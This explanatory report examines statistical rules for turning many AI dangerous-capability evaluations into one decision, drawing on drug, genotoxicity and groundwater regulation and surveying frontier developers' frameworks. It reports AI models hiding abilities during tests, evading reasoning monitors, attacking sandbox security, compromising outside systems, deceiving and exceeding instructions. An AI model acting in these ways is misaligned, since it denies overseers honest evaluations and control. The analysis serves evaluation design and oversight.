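Sometimes serious harm requires several dangerous skills, not just one. Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, introduced a test that suits such cases. According to *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021), its null hypothesis is that at most k − 1 of n individual null hypotheses are false. Rejecting it means concluding that at least k are false. In genetics, for example, researchers may want to know whether a gene variant is linked to a trait in at least k of n studies.

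A simple version of the test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and rejects if the k-th smallest is at most:

alpha / (n − k + 1)

To see why, suppose that at most k − 1 null hypotheses are false. Then at least one group of n − k + 1 hypotheses contains only true nulls. The evaluator applies Bonferroni's method to every group of that size and rejects the claim that at most k − 1 are false only if every group contains a small enough p-value. A false rejection therefore requires rejecting the group of true nulls, which happens with probability at most alpha. The group with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject, and its smallest p-value is the k-th smallest overall, so the evaluator needs to check only that one.

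With k = 1, the test is Bonferroni's method, an "any" rule. With k = n, every p-value has to be at most alpha, which is the "all" rule for co-primary endpoints. Values of k between 1 and n give rules between "any" and "all".

Suppose making a certain weapon takes five skills, and the likely users already have two of them, but which two can't be known in advance. The developer therefore sets the alarm at k = 3. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.09 and 0.40, the third smallest is 0.012, which is below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The evaluator can conclude that the model is above the line on at least three skills.

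The count rule supports a much weaker conclusion. Sixteen flags among 200 tasks show that at least one task is dangerous, not that 16 are, because chance alone would produce about ten flags. It takes 17 flags to show that at least two tasks are dangerous, and 18 to show that at least three are.

A middle value of k is also useful when grading is unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into viruses and get past screening by DNA synthesis companies. To reach even the lower of two levels of concern, the model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid designs and pass some that wouldn't work.

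Suppose a dangerous model gets a passing grade on each pathogen 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, independently. The three rules then compare as follows:

| Pathogens that must pass | Alarm for the dangerous model | Alarm for the harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| At least 5 of 10 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | 35% | practically never |

Under these assumptions, requiring five of the ten works far better than requiring only one or all ten. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a flaw in the grader could affect the results for many pathogens at once. But requiring all ten is hard to defend when a single working virus could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

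### The case for acting on a single flag

The main reason to act on even a single flag is that a missed danger may be impossible to undo. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't withdraw a stolen copy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) observes that being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

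Success on a task also proves that a model has the ability to do it, whereas failure may only reflect poor prompting. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to find and exploit software flaws. It initially succeeded on 5% of the flaws of one type. With better tools and instructions, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them when allowed several.

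Poor prompting matters more for strict rules than for lenient ones. If it reduces the dangerous task's distance from the line to 1.5 standard errors, down from 3, a threshold of 0.05 still flags the task 44% of the time, but the retest rule flags it only 6% of the time and Bonferroni's method only 2%.

Some tasks, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, are almost impossible to complete by luck, unlike answering a multiple-choice question. If a safe model would never succeed at a task, one success is enough to raise the alarm, with no correction for multiple tests. The evaluator only has to rule out errors such as a faulty scoring program or a solution that leaked into the training data.

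The any-flag rule also gives fewer false alarms for models below the line. It raises a false alarm 56% of the time for a model 1 standard error below the line on all 200 tasks, and 2.6% of the time for a model 2 standard errors below. Adding items to a task increases this distance in standard errors without any change in the model. A model with a true success rate of 45% is 1 standard error below the line on a 100-item task but 2 below it on a 400-item task. Models close to the line still cause many false alarms, but they deserve a second look anyway.

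### The case against

When models score close to the threshold, however, a rule that doesn't correct for multiple tests would stop almost every release. People learn to ignore an alarm that always sounds, or they raise the threshold until it stops, and then a real warning has no effect. Environmental regulators have the same problem when they test many wells for many chemicals.

A crossed threshold may count for little, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* notes that in one experimental setup the model sped up a task 427-fold, when the threshold was 100-fold. By then, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly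 on a survey of 16 employees. The tests were too easy to show whether the model had reached the level that mattered. A correction for multiple tests would not have prevented this problem, because the high scores were not due to chance.

Developers can also change their thresholds. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for rewriting its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test used to be whether a model could help people make and use such weapons, and is now whether it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the critic argues that the new threshold is higher, so a model below it may still be above the old one. The new wording does look more demanding, but nothing shows that frequent alarms caused the change. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing the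 evaluation rather than debating them during it.

A flag may also remove a reason to think a model is safe without showing that it is dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a test task as useful for showing safety only if a model that fails it couldn't do the dangerous task either. A model that succeeds at the test task raises a flag, but it may still be unable to do the dangerous one. For example, a model that can answer questions about growing viruses may be unable to guide a novice through the work.

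### More testing or a stopped release

Much of this disagreement disappears if a flag leads only to another test and an alarm stops a release. A false flag then does little harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated benchmarks take days, and that closer tests of particular dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It says developers may prefer to err on the side of further testing, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A false alarm does much more harm, which justifies a stricter standard. The retest rule works this way, with a threshold of 0.05 for more testing and 0.005 for stopping.

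The trigger for further testing can also use a lower line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a safety buffer, in which developers set the warning level below the capability threshold so that they have time to prepare. If the warning line is 1 standard error below the danger line, Bonferroni's method catches the dangerous task 70% of the time instead of 32%, but a model exactly on the danger line in all 200 tasks causes a warning 73% of the time. That rate is acceptable if the consequence is another test. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such buffers between one model and the next, because nobody can predict how far the early signs of an ability are from the dangerous ability itself.

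Two alarm levels protect the public only if the developer delays release or adds safeguards until the second result arrives. The plan must also cover what happens if that result is unclear. In Anthropic's simulated social media campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for a higher level of concern about manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated users rather than people. Both reasons are sensible, but they concern the test's design, so a developer could decide before running the test how to interpret a score in that range.

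If a flag lapses unless a retest confirms it, the rule catches danger concentrated in one task 61% of the time. The opposite default keeps the flag until a retest shows, at an alpha of 0.05, that the model is below the line. This raises the catch rate to 91%, because a retest would almost never clear the dangerous task by mistake. But a model exactly on the line in every task would almost never be cleared, and even one that is 1 standard error below it would remain blocked about 45% of the time. A developer could reduce the 45% with larger retests, so this default places the burden of uncertainty on the party that can do most to remove it.

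## How drug, chemical and groundwater regulators set alarms

Regulators of drugs, chemicals and groundwater have long had to decide which of many safety results should raise an alarm. Their approaches range from making no correction for the number of tests to setting a single limit on the false-alarm rate for a whole site. Regulators changed some of their rules because they produced too many false alarms.

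### Drugs: correction for claims but not for warnings

The EMEA applies its rules on multiple testing to claims of benefit but mostly does not apply them to signs of harm. If a company wants to claim a safety advantage, such as less bleeding than on an older drug, the EMEA treats that outcome like any primary endpoint. When a large number of tests serves only to flag possible risks, the agency calls correcting for the number of tests "counterproductive for considerations of safety". Some flags will then be false, so reviewers have to judge each one by what they know of the drug's pharmacology.

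The EMEA also gives p-values for side effects little weight, because a large difference in a serious side effect is worrying whatever its p-value. If 30 patients die on a drug and 18 on placebo, in equal-sized groups, the two-sided p-value is about 0.11. That is not significant, but few regulators would ignore the difference.

The EMEA can therefore apply two standards to the same outcome. If deaths fall in a trial that missed its primary endpoint, as in the US carvedilol programme, it wants further studies before it accepts the benefit. But if deaths rise, it may refuse a licence even if the testing plan did not mention deaths. It may also exclude a group of patients from the licence if that group shows a strong, unexplained sign of harm.

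The EMA released a draft revision for comment in 2017, but its page for the guideline, *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials*, lists no version that has replaced the 2002 text. The FDA makes a similar distinction in its 2022 guidance, which covers safety outcomes only if the company tests them as formal hypotheses.

### When one case is enough

During a trial, nobody can wait for the final analysis to find out whether a drug is dangerous. US regulations, set out in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, require companies to report suspected side effects that are serious and not already documented for the drug. They must also report a known serious side effect if it becomes more frequent. The evidence they need depends mainly on how often the event happens without the drug:

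| Type of event | Example | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, and typically caused by drugs | Severe liver injury | A single case |
| Rare in these patients, but not a typical drug effect | Tendon rupture | One or more cases |
| Common in these patients anyway | Complications of the disease under study | A higher rate than in a control group |
| Already known as a side effect | Any serious one in the trial documents | A clinically important rise above the documented rate |

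The company has 15 days to notify the FDA and all the doctors running its trials. If the event is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, the company has seven days to notify the FDA.

If an event affects 1 in 100,000 people over the length of a trial, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,000 untreated patients is 1%, so a single case is informative. But with 100 such types of event, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 63%. This is a good reason for the regulations to require more than rarity before a single case counts. FDA's draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) says that a tendon rupture will often need a second case, unless something else points to the drug, such as the problem returning when the patient takes it again.

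For common events, the draft describes two ways to compare the groups. In the first, the company predicts how many events the patients would have had without the drug, then tracks the combined total for both groups without revealing who received it. The company compares the groups only if the total is well above the prediction.

This protects the trial from bias but makes the alarm less sensitive. Suppose the drug and placebo groups each have 500 patients, and the company expects 2% of all patients to have a heart attack, or 20 in total. A trigger of 30 heart attacks gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the drug doubles the risk, the expected total rises only to 30, because the placebo group's risk doesn't change. The trial reaches the trigger only slightly more than half the time.

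In the second approach, the company regularly compares the groups for every serious event that has occurred in more than three or four patients. With fewer cases, even the most lopsided split could easily be due to chance. If the drug has no effect, three cases will all fall in the drug group 1 time in 8, and five cases 1 time in 32. The final guidance, issued in December 2025, revised the recommended approaches to reduce the need to reveal patients' treatments (Federal Register, 2025).

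Companies may set numerical reporting thresholds in advance, but according to the draft, the decision whether to report is almost never a simple application of a planned analysis. Waiting for statistical significance may also delay a report when other evidence already points to the drug as the cause. That evidence includes a stronger effect at higher doses, a plausible mechanism and the same imbalance in several trials. If the FDA later disagrees with a company's decision, it looks mainly at the company's process and reasoning.

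### Too many reports

Companies have reported far more than the FDA can use. Its cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year between 2006 and 2014. Reviewers audited 160 reports from 2015 and found only 22 informative. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, an agency official complains that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

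The regulations have distinguished between single cases and group comparisons since 2010, yet the number of reports per drug programme rose slightly after the change. This is probably because failing to report a real danger can have serious consequences for a company, while an unnecessary report does it little harm. The regulations state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which encourages honest reporting but also removes a reason to hold back unnecessary reports.

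According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the audit called on companies to find out why they were over-reporting. DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* interprets the current rules as now requiring a group comparison for any decision to report an event that is common in the patients anyway.

### Grouping side effects by body system

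At the end of a trial, statisticians may compare dozens of types of side effect between the groups. Mehrotra and Heyse (2004), in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*, proposed a correction for this purpose. They developed it with John Tukey, who named it the double false discovery rate. It uses the fact that side effects fall into body systems, such as the skin or the digestive system:

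1. Take the smallest p-value in each body system.
2. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method to these smallest p-values, to find which body systems show a signal.
3. Apply the method again to all the side effects within each of those systems.
4. Flag a side effect only if it passes both steps.

One of their examples compared 148 toddlers who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with 132 in a comparison group. There were 40 types of side effect in eight body systems. Without correction, four had p-values below 0.05:

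| Side effect | Combined vaccine | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.003 |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg method to all 40 at once would flag nothing at 0.05, since the adjusted p-value for irritability is 0.003 × 40, or 0.12. The first step adjusts across eight body systems instead, which lowers it to 0.003 × 8, or 0.024. Irritability also passes within its own system, so it keeps its flag. The other three side effects lose theirs because their systems, skin and digestive, each have an adjusted p-value of 0.077 in the first step.

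The correction's failure to flag the measles-like rash supports the EMEA's view. The vaccine contains weakened measles virus, so the rash is a plausible side effect, and a reviewer who knew this would want to look at eight cases against one. The correction uses only the p-values and the grouping, so it is more useful for deciding which of many unexplained differences to examine first than for dismissing one that has an obvious explanation.

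The first step also favours body systems with more tests, because the smallest of many p-values is more likely to be low by chance. Mehrotra and Adewale corrected this in 2012 by adjusting the p-values within each system before choosing the smallest.

### Chemicals: when any positive result counts

Laboratories test whether new chemicals damage genetic material, which can lead to cancer. The traditional battery has three tests, which look for mutations in bacteria (the Ames test), mutations in mouse cells, and damaged chromosomes in mammalian cells. Under the usual rule, one positive result made a chemical suspect, and the manufacturer then had to explain the result or run further tests, often on animals.

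Kirkland, Aardema and colleagues checked this rule against more than 700 chemicals already tested for cancer in rodents, in *Evaluation of the ability of a battery of three in vitro genotoxicity tests to discriminate rodent carcinogens and non-carcinogens* (2005). Of the 206 carcinogens that had been through all three tests, 19 were negative in every one, so the battery's sensitivity was 91%.

But between 75% and 95% of the non-carcinogens also had at least one positive result, depending on which tests made up the battery. Getting at least one positive result was therefore about as likely for a non-carcinogen as for a carcinogen, so it hardly changed the odds that a chemical was carcinogenic. The false-positive rate for ordinary chemicals may be lower, because researchers often ran rodent studies on chemicals they already suspected.

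The "any" rule explains only part of this. The Ames test alone gave a positive result for 26% of the non-carcinogens. Each of the mammalian cell tests did so for more than 55%, so even one of them used alone would have been wrong more often than right. If the three tests were independent, at least one would be positive for about 85% of the non-carcinogens.

A statistical correction would not have helped either, because most of these false positives came from real cell damage rather than chance. The damage occurred under conditions that would not arise in a living animal. Very high doses can damage cells in ways that lower doses don't, and some of the cell lines had lost part of their normal ability to respond to damage. A retest under the same conditions would usually have produced the same false positive.

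Regulators and laboratories therefore changed the tests. In 2011, the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards, cut the normal maximum concentration in mammalian cell tests to a tenth. It also let companies skip these tests if they instead looked for genetic damage in two tissues of living animals. That year, Kirkland and colleagues concluded that the Ames test and one test for chromosome damage were sufficient to detect the relevant chemicals. The third test had added many false alarms but few real detections. The UK's Committee on Mutagenicity recommended the same pair as the first stage of testing.

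### Groundwater: one error budget for a whole site

Operators of landfills and hazardous waste sites in the United States must check whether anything is leaking into the groundwater. They compare water from wells around the site with background measurements of clean water. According to the standards organisation ASTM, a site may have 5 to 100 or more wells and test each for 10 to 50 or more substances. A single round can therefore involve over a thousand tests.

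The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out a way to handle multiple tests in its Unified Guidance of March 2009. EPA's *Groundwater Monitoring Statistics* notes that this document replaced guidance from 1989 and 1992, and that the agency later corrected procedural and calculation errors in it.

For some types of test, the older regulations set a *minimum* false positive rate of 1%, because the EPA feared that operators would otherwise use tests too weak to detect a leak. But with 100 independent tests at 1%, a clean site has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The 2009 guidance instead limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere on the site to 10% a year.

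Suppose a site tests ten wells for ten substances once a year, which makes 100 tests. The EPA's formula is the same as Šidák's, so each test gets a false positive rate of:

1 − 0.9^(1/100) = 0.00105

Bonferroni's method gives almost the same result, 0.001. The budget covers only one year, so a clean site still has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. The regulations therefore let operators show that a significant result came from a sampling error or natural variation.

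#### Minimum power and retests

The EPA pairs this limit with a standard for power. If an average concentration rises 3 standard deviations above background, a test should detect it at least 55 to 60% of the time within a year, and if it rises 4, at least 80 to 85% of the time. The operator has to calculate power for the hardest case, in which one substance has contaminated one well and everything else is clean. These defaults apply when nobody knows what increase would be harmful.

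At 0.001 per test, one sample from each well falls far short of the standard. The next table compares three designs for the 100-test site, assuming normally distributed measurements. In the designs with a retest, the alarm sounds only if the first and second samples both exceed the limit.

| Design | Detects a rise of 3 standard deviations | Detects a rise of 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
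| EPA's minimum | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| One sample, 10 background measurements | 18% | 40% |
| One sample and a retest, 10 background measurements | 44% | 78% |
| One sample and a retest, 20 background measurements | 62% | 91% |

A false alarm now requires two samples that are high by chance, so the operator can lower the limit from 4.5 to 2.7 standard deviations above the background average. This more than doubles the chance of detecting the smaller rise. The retest alone falls just short of the EPA's minimum, but the retest combined with 20 background measurements meets it, because the measurements give a better estimate of normal levels. A clean site would need only about two retests a year.

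#### Fewer substances on the list

The EPA says that testing for more substances does not make monitoring more powerful, contrary to common belief. A site that tests 20 wells for 40 substances twice a year runs 1,600 tests, so each test is allowed a false positive rate of only 0.0000625. With ten substances, the allowed rate is four times as high, which makes each test more powerful. The EPA suggests formal tests for perhaps 10 to 15 substances that reliably indicate a leak. Chemicals that leak together, such as benzene and toluene at an oil refinery, don't all need to be on the list.

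Operators still measure the other substances. If one of them has never appeared in the background water, two consecutive samples containing a measurable amount trigger the alarm. These substances don't count towards the 10% budget because laboratories set the reporting limit so high that clean water should almost never reach it. A short list therefore doesn't prevent operators from detecting a new kind of leak.

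#### What an alarm leads to

After a confirmed increase, the operator must test for more substances and compare the results with fixed protection standards, many of them based on health. Clean-up (corrective action) begins only if a concentration is significantly above its standard. The burden of proof then changes, and to end the clean-up the operator must show statistically that every relevant substance is below its standard, which is a rule-out claim in the "all" form.

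The EPA describes a coastal landfill where a measure of dissolved salts was significantly higher in every well downstream of the site than in the one upstream. Investigators at first blamed the landfill, but seawater was mixing with a nearby river and seeping into the downstream wells. The difference was real and would have passed any correction or retest, but the landfill was probably not its cause.

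### What carries over to AI testing

These regulators mostly investigate after a first signal and reserve stricter measures for stronger evidence. The landfill and genetic test examples show why the investigation needs a different kind of evidence, not just more data from the same test. An AI developer could use a new grader or a study with people to follow up when an automated task signals a possible problem.

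The EPA's scheme is the closest model for an alarm over hundreds of AI tasks, because it limits false alarms across the whole set and requires a minimum chance of detecting a single real problem. The FDA's distinction is also useful, because success on a task that no safe model could complete needs no comparison, like a case of severe liver injury, while a moderately high score on a multiple-choice test needs one.

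That comparison is harder to find for AI. Drug trials have control groups, and landfills have clean water nearby. The nearest equivalent for a new model is its predecessor, but AI models improve with almost every generation, and the EPA's tests assume that the background has no trend. An alarm that went off whenever a model scored significantly above the last one would go off for almost every new model. Developers therefore have to set the danger threshold by judgement, and adding test items can't correct a threshold that is in the wrong place.

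Groundwater regulators also get repeated chances to detect a leak. If each year's tests have a 55% chance of detecting a persistent leak, and results are independent from year to year, the chance of detecting it within three years is about 91%. An AI developer may get only one chance before a release, so 55% power would be far too low.

Finally, an AI model, unlike groundwater, may recognise a test and behave differently, or hide an ability that it would use elsewhere. This would lower its scores on many tasks at once, and on any retest that it also recognises. The power calculation would then be wrong, however carefully the developer had chosen the thresholds.

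## How AI developers turn many evaluations into one decision

Most large AI developers publish a framework that names the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each would require. These frameworks give much less detail about how developers turn many test results into one finding. A company could act on any single signal, clear a model only if it passes every test, combine the results into an aggregate score, or leave the finding to a committee's judgement. Most developers use fixed cut-offs to decide what needs a closer look, then use judgement to reach the finding itself.

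### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help with making known threats, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process without human intervention.

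The finding takes four steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests before a release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.
2. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
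4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. This is close to an all-pass rule. But the framework doesn't include the indicative thresholds or specify how many tests must cross them before the group has to act. Crossing them doesn't determine the finding by itself, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

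The requirement to pass every test is strict for a model near the thresholds. If an indicative threshold is a plain score with no allowance for chance, a model whose true performance is exactly at the threshold will reach it about half the time. With ten independent tests, a model exactly at every threshold would stay below all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. But this strictness provides little protection if the group can explain away a crossing.

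OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI suggests either finding a way to overcome this or using a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. Its framework gives no method for calculating that bound.

### Counting a model as dangerous until OpenAI can rule it out

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new framework covers a wider range of harm, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, whereas the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

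The newer document keeps much the same decision procedure, in which the developer chooses performance levels in advance and then judges all the evidence. It adds that some tests, such as the questions about growing viruses mentioned earlier, can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish one.

It also states that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This reverses the null hypothesis, so a model is presumed dangerous until the evidence supports a rule-out claim. In the earlier example of a 100-item task, the scores from 40 to 60 that led to neither an alarm nor a rule-out would all count as crossings under this rule.

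This is the most cautious rule in either document, but it describes what OpenAI has done and doesn't bind the company to do the same again. It also has no alpha or margin, so the people reviewing the evidence must decide for themselves what "unable to rule out" means.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI publicly applied the rule on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It gave no scores and no rule for combining them, but it immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

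By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much more of the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
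- During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The threshold is therefore an "any" rule, but its first condition has several parts that must all hold.

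The published expert findings concern one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether success on these implied success on "many" systems. It probably does, because both are among the hardest kinds of target and neither can be broken into by luck. A rule requiring success on at least k of n named systems, like the partial conjunction tests described earlier, would have defined "many" as a specific number before the results came in.

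The two unreported flaws are a good argument for judgement. The test was about known flaws, so a rule that counted only its planned score would have left out these two. Nobody had planned to test deaths in the carvedilol trials either. But unlike a fall in deaths, a working attack on an unknown flaw can't be due to chance.

### What followed from the finding

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it formally placed the model at the Critical level. The timing matters because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. By the time it declared the Critical level, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Judgement therefore affected both the finding and its timing, although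 the earlier "cannot rule out" conclusion had triggered many of the same precautions.

The evidence on the safeguards is harder to assess than the evidence on ability. In one test, the evaluators gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. How strong the evidence from Astra's result is depends on the number of runs, which the post doesn't give. If there were no attempts in 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at an alpha of 0.05.

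OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares the two models on a larger scale, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the other model. The overview also reports that Astra has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly when it had told the model to do so, but the finding weakens any later claim that a low score shows the model lacks an ability.

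### A single alert that can stop a training run

OpenAI's clearest published alarm rule applies to training. It came after AI agents taking a cyber test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring.

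In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

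This is an any-signal rule with a built-in check, and OpenAI treats the model as suspect until it passes the check. The rule is practical here because pausing a training run for an hour is a minor disruption compared with cancelling a release. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what is needed to run the models it covers.

A similar monitor runs when the public uses Astra, where false alarms interrupt customers. OpenAI warned users that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, and plans to keep adjusting it so that this happens less often. These adjustments trade fewer false alarms for more missed problems, so the rate of missed problems is worth publishing alongside the rate of interruptions.

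### The model that missed an unpublished bar

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It reportedly did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

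This decision, which wasn't about a capability threshold, resembles the guardrail tests at Spotify, where a significant decline in any important measure can block a change. Comparing a model with the previous one makes more sense for behaviour than for ability, because developers expect each model to be more capable but have no reason to accept one that is more deceptive.

Neither account includes the size of the decline, the number of evaluations or the score that would have been good enough. The number of evaluations matters because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose OpenAI had compared two equally honest models on 20 independent tests, each at a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The newer model would have a 40% chance of looking significantly worse on at least one test, and a 9% chance on two or more. Jain's reference to high levels of deception suggests a decline too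 large to be chance, but outsiders can't check this from the published facts. The decision therefore counts as judgement, even if OpenAI has a more exact rule internally.

OpenAI may soon write more of this down. In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day as the GPT-6.1 decision, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

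A safety case is still judgement, but it requires the company to write its reasoning out in a form that others can attack.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic made a similar change earlier in the year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, linked each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. If the company could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to apply the stronger safeguards. A rule-out claim like this works only if the tests are hard enough for a dangerous model to score differently from a safe one.

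By February 2026 the tests for AI research were no longer hard enough, so for Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey mentioned earlier. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that, with better tools, the model could replace such a researcher within three months. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence.

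Zero out of 16 is weak statistical evidence. If the 16 were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of all employees could hold the opposite view, at an alpha of 0.05. The respondents' expertise matters more than their number, but they were judging their own employer's product. Anthropic partly avoided the problem by preparing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the underlying requirement, an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

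Version 3 of the policy, also from February 2026, mostly replaced the automatic link between thresholds and safeguards with regular risk reports, so no particular test result now forces a particular response. In each report, Anthropic assesses a model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger together, and argues that the overall risk is acceptable. Outsiders can then examine the argument, as METR and MCNAIR have done with some of Anthropic's conclusions.

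Some individual tests, such as the virus design test for Claude Mythos 5.1 described earlier, still use fixed rules, but the overall finding about that model's biological risk was a judgement.

### Alerts at Google DeepMind and numeric limits at xAI

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which creates the kind of safety buffer described earlier. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), once a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan. An alert in any one risk area requires a plan, whatever the results in the others. The plan's content is a matter of judgement, and an alert need not stop a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google DeepMind released it while testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

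xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is unusual in publishing numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. Since a model had to meet both limits, this is an all-pass rule.

Anyone can check such a rule, but if xAI simply compares the observed rate with the 5% limit, a model over the limit can pass by chance. In a test of 100 queries, a model with a true answer rate of 8% would score below 5% about 9% of the time. To show at an alpha of 0.05 that its true rate is below 5%, a model could answer at most one of the 100 queries.

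The answer rate is also an average over all the queries. If 4% of the queries concerned one dangerous topic, a model could answer all of those, refuse the rest and still pass. The limit on lying is precise but lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would meet it.

### What the EU Code requires

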